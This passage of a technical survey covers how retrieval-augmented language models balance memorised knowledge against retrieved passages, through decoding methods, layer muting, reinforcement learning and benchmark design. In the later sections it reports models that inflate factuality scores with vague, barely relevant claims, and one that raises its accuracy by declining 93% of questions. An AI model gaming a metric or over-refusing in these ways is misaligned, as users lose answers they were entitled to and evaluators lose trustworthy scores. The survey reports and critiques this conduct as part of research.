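Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, also want answers to stay close to the passages, but they leave memory-only predictions out of the calculation. They compare ordinary RAG with a second prediction in which the model sees the documents and the partly written answer, but not the question. Each token's score is

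p_full^(1/(1 + ρ)) × p_docs^(ρ/(1 + ρ)).

At ρ = 0 the method is ordinary RAG, and as ρ grows the retrieved documents increasingly outweigh the model's parametric knowledge. The method raises ρ when the two predictions disagree and lowers it when the retriever's relevance scores are poor.

This method doesn't use the 0.90 probability that the model assigns to the true birth year from memory, so the model's memory can't count against that year. If the prediction from the documents alone also favours the true year, the blend must too. If that prediction gives the true year only 0.20, the year's probability falls from 55% to 36% at ρ = 1. The documents-only prediction may be weak at the start of an answer because the model makes it without the question.

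Shihab and colleagues report that their method has better factual accuracy and citations than ordinary RAG and earlier decoding methods, on tests that include biographies scored with FActScore. A fixed ρ improved results, and adjusting it improved them further. The relevance scores help protect against poor search results, but not against a page that is on topic and false.

### GuarantRAG: two drafts, one answer

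A long answer also needs structure, and a model that copies facts from passages can lose that structure. *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called GuarantRAG. One model writes a draft from memory, which provides the structure, and a second model writes a draft from the documents, which provides the facts. GuarantRAG combines the two drafts while writing the final answer.

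A specially trained copy of the model writes the evidence draft. In each training example, the retrieved text is the preferred response and the model's answer from memory is the rejected one, even if that answer was correct. Zhao and colleagues accept this because the copy is only meant to report the documents' content.

Another small model then splits the evidence draft into pieces with one fact each. As the original model writes the final answer, the system finds the piece closest in meaning to the current sentence and adds it to the model's internal state:

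new state = state + γ × (vector for the piece).

The state is the list of numbers from which the model calculates its logits, and γ sets how strongly the evidence affects them. GuarantRAG therefore changes the token probabilities indirectly, so the two probabilities in the birth-year example aren't enough to predict its effect.

With Qwen3-8B, the rate of unsupported claims fell from 32.6% under ordinary RAG to 15.7%. On ELI5, a set of questions that need paragraph-length explanations, an average of several quality scores rose from 61.5 to 74.6. People rated the answers' organisation at 4.68 out of 5, compared with 4.15 for ordinary RAG and 4.72 for answers from memory, so the memory draft seems to preserve structure.

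It is less clear how much of this comes from the combined decoding. When Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, the largest loss came from removing the training penalty for evidence drafts longer than the memory draft. That penalty could also limit informativeness. If the model learned little about a subject in training, its memory draft may be short, which leaves less room in the evidence draft for what the documents add.

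### When neither source is reliable

The methods so far always produce an answer. If the model doesn't know a fact and the search has missed it, any weighting of the two sources will give a guess. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, added a third prediction, from a prompt that tells the model to decline if it lacks the information. The combined logits are

w_m × memory + w_c × passage + (1 − w_m − w_c) × declining.

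The weights come from how much more certain the model is with the real question or passage than with a blank placeholder. Call these gains r_m and r_c. Then

w_m = r_m² / (r_m + r_c) and w_c = r_c² / (r_m + r_c).

If both gains are 0.9, each source gets a weight of 0.45 and declining gets 0.10. If both are 0.1, declining gets 0.90. If only one source is informative, it gets most of the weight that doesn't go to declining.

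To test this, Kim and colleagues built a set of questions in which the model knew half of the answers, and paired each question with both a relevant and an irrelevant passage. A quarter of the cases were therefore unanswerable. The table shows results, in per cent, for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions. The last row shows a version that smooths the weights from one token to the next.

| Method | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
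|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with passage | 50.0 | 0.3 | 49.8 |
| Prompt that allows declining | 38.4 | 18.9 | 42.7 |
| ACD (no declining) | 62.4 | 0.1 | 37.5 |
| Contrastive decoding with abstention | 53.2 | 15.1 | 31.7 |

Contrastive decoding with abstention gave the fewest wrong answers, but its share of questions answered correctly was about 9 points lower than ACD's. When it answered, it was right 62.6% of the time, against 62.5% for ACD, so on this dataset it picked which questions to decline no better than chance. It did better on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, where the share of its answers that were right rose by about 5 points.

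Kim and colleagues assumed that every passage was factual, so the unhelpful passages in their test were irrelevant rather than false. A convincing false passage would make the model more certain, so the formula would reduce the weight on declining when the user most needed the model to decline.

### Assumptions, cost and long answers

| Method | What it assumes about the passages | Extra computation | Longer outputs tested |
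|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | They are right | One more prediction per token | Summaries |
| AdaCAD | They are right where the sources differ | One more prediction per token | Summaries |
| CK-PLUG | Set by the dial, or by the model's certainty | One more prediction per token | Explanations, dialogue |
| CoCoA | They deserve trust when the model is confident in them | One more prediction per token | Summaries, long answers |
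| Intent-guided decoding | Depends on the mode | Four more predictions per token, plus short trial answers | None |
| Accept or Repair | They are right | 1.71 times the tokens of normal sampling | Single sentences |
| Grounded Decoding | They are right if the retriever scores them highly | One more prediction per token, with the documents in both inputs | Biographies |
| GuarantRAG | They are right where the sources differ | Two drafts, a specially trained model and a splitting step | Explanations |
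| Contrastive decoding with abstention | They are relevant or irrelevant, but not false | About double | None |

CAD needed only 1.18 times as much computation as ordinary decoding in the Accept or Repair experiments because the answers were short and the second input left out the passage, which was most of the text. In a long answer, the computation approaches double because the model predicts every token twice. All of these methods except the simpler version of Accept or Repair need access to the model's probabilities or internal state, so a company that rents a model through an interface that returns only text can't use them.

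The tests on longer outputs mostly measure faithfulness to the supplied text. On five sets of long answers, CoCoA raised Llama 3.1 70B's average score for agreement with that text from 75.9 to 79.5, while AdaCAD scored 78.3. A true claim from memory would lower this score if the text didn't support it. FActScore, which Shihab and colleagues used, measures only precision. None of these results measures how many true claims the answers gain or lose.

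CAD and AdaCAD may suppress true facts that the passage doesn't mention. The contrast has no effect on such a fact if the model's predictions are the same with and without the passage, but Tao and colleagues found that models recall fewer facts once their input contains a passage. Suppose a true fact that only the model's memory contains has a probability of 0.80 without the passage and 0.60 with it. CAD treats this drop as evidence against the fact, even though the passage doesn't contradict it, and at a = 1 lowers the probability to 0.36.

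## Can the balance be built into the model?

Decoding methods correct a model's predictions, usually by making a second prediction for every token. Changing the model itself avoids this extra computation. Researchers have weakened the layers that seem to hold facts, trained models to answer from memory when a passage is unhelpful, and kept facts out of the weights. These methods shift the balance between memory and retrieved text. However, most of them set a fixed balance during training, and models that get better at using a passage often get worse at recalling facts stored in their weights.

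### Where does a model keep its facts?

A language model keeps a state, a long list of numbers, for each token, and its layers update that state in turn. The attention part of a layer copies information into the state from other tokens, including the words of a retrieved passage. The feed-forward part then processes each token's state separately. It has no direct access to the passage, so what it adds depends heavily on its weights. This makes it a natural place to look for parametric knowledge.

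Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, write the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum over its units, called neurons:

FFN(x) = Σ f(x · kⱼ) vⱼ.

Here x is the token's state, and each neuron j has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. A neuron adds more of its value when the state matches its key more closely, and the function f sets the amount. A neuron whose key matched any text about Steven Spielberg's birth and whose value made "1946" more likely would work like an entry in a lookup table.

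Real layers are less tidy. *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single fact is spread over many neurons, and that different methods of locating it pick out different ones. Earlier work cited in the paper also found that the place where a model stores a fact isn't necessarily the best place to change how it uses that fact. The state that reaches a feed-forward layer already contains whatever attention has copied from the passage, so the layer's output reflects both the passage and the model's stored knowledge.

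### ParamMute: switching off chosen layers

Huang and colleagues looked for layers that are unusually active when a model's answer contradicts the passage. They asked Llama 3 8B each question five times without a passage and kept the answers it gave at least three times. They sorted these answers by whether each agreed with an accurate passage. They then measured the share of neurons active in each layer during the answer, and chose the eight layers where this share rose most for contradictory answers.

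Both groups of answers came from memory, so this compares wrong memorised answers with right ones. The layers identified this way may be more active during errors, rather than supplying memory in general. Switching them off did make the wrong answers less likely.

ParamMute multiplies every activation in the eight layers by a fixed number λ. By default λ is 0, so the layers contribute nothing. Huang and colleagues then train the model to give the correct answer from the passage. They also penalize the model unless the passage makes that answer much more likely.

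The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave each answer, in per cent, averaged over six sets of questions for which the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong.

| Version | Passage's answer | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Training without muting | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Muting without training | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 |

Either muting or training alone has nearly the full effect, so muting adds little to a model that has had the training. Muting the attention parts of the same layers worked almost as well (68.4% and 6.8%), which weakens the case that feed-forward layers are special.

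The test also couldn't show any harm from losing memory, because the memorised answer was always wrong. Harm did appear on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems without passages. The muted model solved 9.9% of them, while a model with ordinary training solved 64.1%. Huang and colleagues read this drop as evidence that muting suppresses parametric knowledge. But these problems mostly require arithmetic and supply their own facts, so the muted layers must do more than store facts. An assistant that reads a price list and adds up an order could well make more mistakes with those layers muted.

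Muting didn't remove all memorised answers either. Huang and colleagues read 50 errors and found that 11 were memorised answers. When asked the same questions five more times, the model repeated 8 of the 11 every time. They suggest that future methods may need to choose between memorised and retrieved knowledge case by case.

### SPARK: a multiplier for every layer and token

SPARK, from some of the same researchers, replaces the fixed λ with a multiplier α that the model calculates afresh at each feed-forward layer for each token. With h for the token's state,

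α = 2σ(w · h + b)

new h = h + α × FFN(Norm(h)).

Norm rescales the state, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1, so α lies between 0 and 2. Each layer has its own w, a list of weights as long as the state, and its own number b. If w · h + b is 0, α is 1 and the layer works as usual. A value of −1 gives an α of 0.54, which weakens the layer, and a value of 1 gives 1.46, which strengthens it. ParamMute's developers use it only to weaken layers.

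All the w and b values start at zero, so the model is unchanged before training. Training adjusts only these values, which number about 131,000 for Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.0016% of the model.

Nobody can label the right α for a given layer and token, so Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

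R = format score + match score.

The format score is 1 if the answer is in the required tags and 0.5 if the tags are correct but empty. The match score is 1 if the answer is the same as a target answer and 0 otherwise.

If the model's memorised answer was wrong, it is trained to give the correct answer when shown a passage that contains it. If its memorised answer was right, it is trained to give that answer even when shown a passage that doesn't contain it. This second case made up 47% of the training examples for one model and 49% for the other.

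### Can a faithfulness reward teach a model when memory should win?

Li and colleagues call the match score a faithfulness reward, but for nearly half the examples the target answer isn't in the passage, so the score rewards correctness instead. A reward for faithfulness to the passage would give no credit for a true answer from memory, so it could only teach the model to avoid such answers. To learn when to prefer memory over the passage, a model needs training questions whose true answers are already known.

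With that kind of reward, SPARK learns to use memory more. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over six datasets. It also includes Knowledgeable-R1, a rival training method.

| Memory | Passage | Original model | Knowledgeable-R1 | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 40.5 | 41.3 | 52.0 |
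| Wrong | Right | 66.1 | 66.0 | 66.1 |

Nearly all of SPARK's gain is on questions where the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong, and its results did not get worse elsewhere. But its score of 52.0 on those questions is still low, because the model had answered them correctly in at least three of five attempts without a passage.

Many of the "wrong" passages are search results on a similar topic that lack the memorised answer, rather than passages that state a false one. One question asks which club based at Old Trafford Joe Ford played for, and the passage is about Peter Ford, who played for Port Vale and Stoke City. Another asks who became president of Mexico in 2000. Its passage describes Fox's reform pledges and the transfer of power that year, but apparently counts as wrong because it doesn't include the full name "Vicente Fox".

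SPARK may therefore have learned to use memory when the passage doesn't answer the question, which is easier than detecting a false passage. Its results on ConFiQA, a benchmark of passages with invented facts, fit this reading. Li and colleagues describe the expected answer in ConFiQA as the one in the passage, and SPARK raised Qwen3-8B's score on multi-step questions from 21.3% to 30.3%. A model that had learned to distrust false passages should have scored lower. It is still useful for a model to fall back on memory when a passage is irrelevant, since EchoQA found that irrelevant passages often keep models from giving answers they know.

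On ordinary questions with correct passages, SPARK raised Qwen3-8B's average only from 75.1 to 75.9. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved from 56.0 to 67.0, but much of that gain came from learning to format answers properly. On three of the datasets, the full reward raised its average from 59.9 to 69.1, while the format score alone raised it to 65.2, more than half of that gain.

SPARK did little damage to the models' other abilities. Qwen3-8B scored 74.7% on the academic questions in MMLU, compared with 74.8% before. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell by 1.2 points, while retraining all of its weights lowered it by up to 5.1 points.

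The match score checks one short answer, so training on it can't teach a model to add true claims from memory to those in a passage. That would require a reward designed for long answers.

### Knowledgeable-R1: rewarding memory when the passage is wrong

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three of four attempts without a passage, but a false passage misleads it every time. If all four answers sampled in training are written with the passage, they all score zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, because no answer scores better than the others.

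*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a way round this, called Knowledgeable-R1. The model writes some answers with the passage and some without it, and training compares them all in one pool. Each answer's advantage is

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

In the example, three of the eight answers are right, so the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The three right answers from memory have an advantage of 1.29, and the five wrong answers have −0.77. Training then makes the right answers more likely when the false passage is in the input. (The full method also trains the model to answer well in each condition separately.)

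Passages are usually helpful in training, so answers from memory would tend to score lower in this comparison. To stop the model from abandoning them, Knowledgeable-R1 multiplies the negative advantages of memorised answers by a factor β between 0.01 and 1. On one dataset β fell to 0.01 within eight training steps, so a wrong answer from memory carried almost no penalty. That could encourage bad guesses, but the measured drop in accuracy was small. When memory was wrong and the passage right, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 69.1% on one set of questions, compared with 72.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

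The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, in per cent, when it received false passages for questions it could answer unaided before training.

| Training | Multi-step questions | Questions with several conflicts | Single-fact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 19.8 | 28.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 57.6 | 46.5 | 62.5 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 89.6 | 79.6 | 66.0 |

Knowledgeable-R1's average gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is 22.9 points, nearly all from the first two types of question. With correct passages, and counting all questions, it scored about 2 points lower than ordinary reinforcement learning on those two types and about 1 point higher on single-fact questions.

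Better resistance to false text can't explain all of this improvement, because training also raised accuracy without any passage, from 25.9% to 36.7% on the full set of multi-step questions. Surprisingly, the trained model scored higher with false passages (43.9%) than with none, perhaps because the false passages still contained some true statements that helped with other steps of the question.

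Half of the passages in training were false, and the result depends heavily on that share. At that level, the model's accuracy when given false passages was 43.9%, compared with 26.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When only 1% of training passages were false, the figures were 17.3% and 14.3%. The paper argues that the remaining gain shows the model has learned to recognise unreliable text. It probably has to some extent, but the gain fell from 17 points to 3. To train a model to trust its memory the right amount, a developer would have to know roughly how often their search tool returns bad passages.

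In SPARK's comparison, Knowledgeable-R1 gained less than one point when the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong. Li and colleagues trained it on a different model and updated only a small set of added weights, which may explain part of the difference. The "wrong" passages also differed, since many of theirs were merely irrelevant.

### Hiding names during pretraining

A more drastic approach is to stop the model from memorising facts about named things. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used software to replace names in the training text with placeholders. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" would become something like "PERSON74 was born in GPE12", where GPE means a country, city or state. A placeholder stands for the same name throughout a document but can stand for a different one in the next. The model can therefore learn how people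 write about births, but not where Obama was born. Dates and numbers stay in the text, and the software misses about 10–13% of names.

When someone asks a question, the software replaces the names in the question and the passages with placeholders, then puts the real names back into the model's answer.

Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether the names were hidden. The table shows average scores at 1.7 billion parameters, with and without text that supplied the relevant facts.

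| Names hidden | With text | Without text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Half | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Three quarters | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All that the software found | 48.1 | 2.9 |

Hiding all the names raised accuracy by 5 points when the model had the text and lowered it by 31 when it didn't. The gain was larger with passages from a simple keyword search of Wikipedia. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 44.9% on Natural Questions and from 52.8% to 63.4% on TriviaQA, and the model declined to answer more often when the evidence was poor. This could suit a system that always searches and has good sources. If the search misses a fact, however, the model has very little knowledge of its own to fall back on, so it loses as much information as under the strictest grounding rule.

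Cohen and colleagues attribute the gain to the model relying less on memory, but other results in the paper suggest that forgetting isn't the main cause. They also continued training an ordinary pretrained model on text with hidden names. That model achieved about three quarters of the full gain, scoring 46.8 with the text provided, while its score without the text fell only to 28.5. The model trained with half the names hidden forgot more and gained less. The comparison isn't exact because the model with continued training received more training in total.

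The placeholders themselves may help by narrowing the choice of answers. If a question begins with "who", only a PERSON placeholder is likely to be the answer. When Cohen and colleagues instead replaced names with random names of the same type, accuracy on Natural Questions rose only from 35.7% to 38.1%. That replacement also breaks the link between a name and its facts, but it doesn't label the name's type.

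The largest model had 3 billion parameters, and no training set exceeded 20 billion tokens, which is very small by current standards. A frontier model stores far more knowledge in its parameters, so it could lose much more.

### Better reading, weaker recall

Ordinary training choices can have the same effect, but milder. After pretraining, developers usually train a model on examples of instructions and good responses, some with a supporting document and some without. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on each kind, using 29,000 examples.

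When the test questions came with passages, the models trained with documents scored an average of 5.5 points higher across 11 datasets than those trained without them. On questions whose passages contradicted common knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer 72.3% of the time when trained with documents and 60.7% when trained without them. When the questions came without passages, the models trained with documents did worse.

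However, training with documents can help a model keep its old knowledge. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues trained models on false facts. The models trained with documents memorised fewer of the false facts and forgot less of what they had known before than those trained without. This is apparently because a model has less need to store an answer in its weights when it can read it in a document.

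Even a change made without training can weaken recall. A model's positional encoding represents where each token is in the input. In very long inputs, the distances between tokens can be larger than the ones the model saw often in training. A method called STRING replaces these with smaller, more familiar distances, which helps the model find information far back in the text.

*Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested STRING on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. STRING improved accuracy when the long text was right and the model's memory was wrong. When memory was right and the text was misleading or irrelevant, STRING lowered accuracy, because the models took answers from the text when they should have relied on memory. The test sets were small, with at most 300 questions each and 93 in one case, but the pattern appeared in both models.

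STRING would look like a pure improvement on most benchmarks for long inputs, because they only test whether a model can find something in the text. Fu and colleagues propose a test that requires both the text and the model's own memory. One question asks for the favourite thing of the person who wrote *The Stranger*. The text gives Albert Camus's favourite thing but doesn't link him to the book, so the model has to remember that he wrote it. Larger Qwen 2.5 models did much better on this test than smaller ones, but size made little difference for Llama 3.1 models.

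### What can change from one request to the next?

An assistant may need to stick strictly to retrieved text for one question and draw freely on its memory for the next, but most of these methods can't switch between the two.

| Method | Fixed after training | Adjustable for each request |
|---|---|---|
| ParamMute | The added training | The strength of muting, λ |
| SPARK | The rule that sets each multiplier | The multipliers adjust automatically, but the user has no dial |
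| Knowledgeable-R1 | The whole balance | Nothing except the prompt |
| Knowledgeless models | The missing facts | Nothing that restores them |
| Training with or without documents | Each model's balance | Which model answers, if the developer keeps both |
| STRING | Nothing, as it needs no training | Whether to use it |

ParamMute has the most convenient control. Huang and colleagues trained the model with λ at 0, then raised λ to 1 without retraining, and the model's score on the maths problems recovered from 9.9% to 63.7%. With λ at 0.5, it scored 54.4%. A system could therefore mute the model's memory for a question about a private document and restore it for the next request, though the added training would still make the model favour passages.

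SPARK leaves the model's original weights unchanged, so a developer could switch SPARK off for a request by setting every multiplier to 1. Making the model rely more on passages would require new training. So would the same change to Knowledgeable-R1, where giving more weight to answers written with the passage raised accuracy from 75.5% to 78.0% when passages were correct, but lowered it from 37.3% to 32.7% when they were false.

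Lee and colleagues compared a single model, trained on a mixture of examples with and without documents, with a pair of specialised models. The best mixture was about half and half, but sending each request to one of the two specialised models worked better. They chose between the two based on whether the request came with a passage. Nearly every request in RAG does, so almost all requests would go to the model with weaker recall, even when the passage was useless. A better rule would also check the passage, for example with a relevance threshold like the one in RE-RAG, and send the question to the other model if the passage failed.

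## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

Many of the gains credited to suppressing a model's memory come from tests in which relying on memory can only lower the score. In tests of long answers, scores depend on which claims the evaluator counts and where it looks for support, and these choices can affect scores more than the method being tested.

### Passages that always contain the answer

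Huang and colleagues tested ParamMute, which switches off some of a model's layers, on their own benchmark, CoFaithfulQA. They started with six existing datasets in which each question comes with a passage that answers it. They kept a question only if the model answered it consistently from memory and two judge models agreed that this answer conflicted with the passage. People who checked a sample agreed with the judges about 90% of the time.

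The test covers 8,155 of the 52,682 questions in the six sets. It leaves out every question to which the model had no steady answer. The model had a steady answer to 32,463 questions, but the test also leaves out three quarters of these because the judges found no conflict between the answer and the passage.

On the questions included in the main results, ParamMute gave the passage's answer about 6 percentage points more often than ordinary RAG. If nothing changed on the excluded questions, the gain across all 52,682 questions would be about 1 point. A loss of 1.2 points on the excluded questions would cancel that gain. ParamMute could also have done better than ordinary RAG on the excluded questions, but the main results don't cover them.

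Adding the excluded questions wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model with no memory could still answer them from the passage. Huang and colleagues also ran a noisier version that added two search results but kept the passage containing the answer. They acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover failed searches, and argue that faithfulness can only be measured when the answer is in the text. That is reasonable for measuring faithfulness, but the test can't measure how much information a reader loses when the search misses something.

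### When the expected answer is false

ConFiQA, a benchmark from *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), uses deliberately false passages. GPT-4 wrote accurate descriptions of well-known people and places, and Bi and colleagues then replaced some of the names. One altered passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and the Bosnian politician Željko Komšić as the leader of the United States. The model must then name the head of state of Moore's country. The expected answer is Komšić, and the real-world answer, Charles III, counts as "stubborn".

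A response that gives both names doesn't count as faithful either. A model that reported the passage's answer and warned that it looks wrong would get no credit, although most readers would probably want that warning.

On the single-fact questions, GPT-4o gave the altered answer 12.1% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight models tested, while Llama 2 7B gave it 61.5% of the time. Bi and colleagues conclude that more advanced models tend to be less faithful. But GPT-4o also gave the original, true answer most often, at 56.7%, compared with 25.6% for Llama 2 7B, so many of the responses that counted against its faithfulness were true.

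ParamMute raised Llama 3 8B's average agreement with ConFiQA's passages from 15.2% to 69.8%. This gain is about nine times the gain on CoFaithfulQA, but the additional answers that agree with the passages are false.

Altered passages can reasonably simulate news that a model hasn't learned yet, where the passage is correct and the model's stored knowledge is out of date. But the score doesn't distinguish a model that accepts updates from one that accepts whatever a passage says.

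Bi and colleagues also trained models to prefer the altered answers to the true ones. To check for side effects, they gave the models multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA without any passage, and no score fell by more than 2.2 points. So the training left most of the models' knowledge in place, but the test doesn't show that they would still use it when given a false or irrelevant passage. The design remains popular, and *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) offers 99,094 altered examples for training models to follow their passages.

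### The same question with and without the evidence

A better test would include passages that lack the answer. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) pair each question with two passages, one that answers it and a near-copy with the key information removed, replaced or made vague. They told 39 models to use only the passage and to say "I don't know" if it wasn't enough. Of these, 35 wrongly answered when the passage was insufficient much more often than they wrongly declined when it was sufficient.

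The benchmark counts a correct answer from memory as an error, which Zhang and colleagues call "internal knowledge leakage". Within most model families, the larger models leaked more, so a model can score lower because it knows more. This scoring rule is a fair test of whether models obey a strict instruction, but it favours strict grounding by definition. The benchmark records correct and incorrect leaked answers separately, so researchers could use the same data to count the correct answers that the rule excludes.

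Their training experiments also show why the pairs matter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on single-fact questions with sufficient passages and multi-step questions with insufficient ones. The model then declined 95.6% of multi-step questions even when the passage was sufficient, and answered 83.2% of single-fact questions even when the passage was insufficient. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the evidence, so it would have looked almost perfect on a test that combined questions and passages in the same way as the training data.

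Jin and colleagues tested intent-guided decoding and rival methods with both correct and false passages. Some of the rival methods did well on individual sets of false passages but often lost accuracy when the passages were correct, which a test with only false passages would not have shown.

### Rewarding precision and detail

Long answers are harder to score, and a model trained to raise its score may do so without becoming more useful. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early model that was asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

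To prevent this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that has three terms:

R = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW.

The first term is close to precision, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The second rewards detail, but the logarithm means each further claim adds less. In the third, W is 1 if a judge model picks the answer over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

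The model reasons before it answers but has no search tool, so every claim comes from memory. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
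| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The main result, a precision gain of 23.1 points with 23% more supported claims, comes from the fourth row, where the detail term has a weight of zero. Even without the detail term, the first term slightly favours longer answers because of the 1 added to T. At a precision of 68%, an answer with 10 claims scores 0.62 on the first term and one with 40 scores 0.66.

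The model trained with the largest weight on detail made 88% more supported claims than the untrained model, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. The result in the third row is more worrying. That model has the highest precision in the table and the second-highest number of supported claims, so F1@K would probably rank it near the top, yet GPT-4o chose its answers least often. Chen and colleagues examined these answers and found that general statements barely relevant to the question had inflated both numbers.

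Both the reward and the final test use VeriScore, though different models do the checking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks, and that they did no human validation because of the cost.

### Five methods, reproduced

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods that train models to be more factual, including this one, which they call FactGRPO. They could not fully reproduce any of them.

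FLAME raised the precision of biographies, as its paper claimed. But its paper also reported no loss of helpfulness, with a win rate of 51.2% against ordinary training, and the reproduction got 37.7%. The released FactAlign model beat its starting point, while a retrained version did worse than its own. (Amatya and colleagues had to leave out part of the training data.)

KnowRL's released model reproduced its published gain on SimpleQA, where its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But accuracy here counts only the questions the model answered, and the share it declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. Out of 500 questions, the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

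Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with the untrained model on two sets of short questions and two sets of long answers. None was significantly better overall, and FactGRPO and FAITH, the fifth method, lost about 18 and 25 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA. There were two significant gains, both on biographies after the removal of irrelevant claims:

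- FAITH had higher precision, but its "biographies" were a few words long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average.
- FactGRPO's F1@K was 0.017 higher with K = 20. With K = 23, the difference was no longer significant.

The reproduction is weak evidence against FactGRPO. It ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and updated only a small set of added weights. Amatya and colleagues say their run sets a limit only on what a tenth of the training can achieve. They also trained each method only once. The 23-point gain may well be real, but nobody has yet confirmed it with comparable training.

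### Which claims count?

None of these five methods was tested with retrieved passages, but the problems that Amatya and colleagues found with the scoring apply to any comparison of long answers. VeriScore gives credit for supported claims even if they are irrelevant or repeated. When FactGRPO was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it had no information about him and explained garden design instead. VeriScore counted "Garden designers design and plan gardens" as a supported claim.

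Removing credit for irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of varied factual requests. The table shows the results for Alpaca-Fact.

| Model | Supported claims | Precision (%) | Precision, relevant claims only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.9 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 18.2 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 18.1 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
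| KnowRL | 20.8 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 17.6 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FAITH | 0.1 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

FactGRPO falls from first place to a tie for last among the models that wrote full answers, but the differences between those models are too small to be significant.

The source of evidence made an even larger difference. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the article supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote full answers. FactGRPO and FLAME had scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but scored above it with Wikipedia, and FactGRPO's lead was significant.

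Either change could reverse a comparison between a strictly grounded answer and one that also uses memory. In the running example, the longer biography adds 10 claims from memory to the 10 from the passages. The table shows what happens when some true claims are no longer credited but still count towards the total.

| Subject and scoring | Strict: P | Strict: F1@K | With memory: P | With memory: F1@K |
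|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure, all true claims count | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Obscure, three true recalled claims are irrelevant | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Obscure, four true claims from the passages are irrelevant | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Famous, checked against the web | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Famous, checked against Wikipedia | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

For the obscure subject, the strict answer scores higher on F1@K as well as precision once three of the recalled claims are irrelevant. If the irrelevant claims come from the passages instead, as often happened when PerplexityAI copied search results, the answer with memory scores higher on both.

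The last row assumes that the passages came from the person's Wikipedia article, so the article supports all 8 true claims taken from the passages but only two fifths of the 9 true claims recalled from memory. Memory then appears to lower precision by 22 points, although checking the claims by web search would show that it raises precision by 5. The two-fifths figure comes from a small model writing about mostly different people, so the real effect could be smaller. Still, checking answers against the same collection that supplied the passages favors strict grounding.

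### Judges, refusals and the choice of K

Two of the paper's authors checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision. If it wrongly rejects recalled claims more often than claims from passages, it also understates how reliable the model's memory is.

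The relevance filter was also too strict. The two authors confirmed only 55% of the claims it had marked as irrelevant, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper limits.

Switching the judge for short answers changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA. Two runs of VeriScore on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

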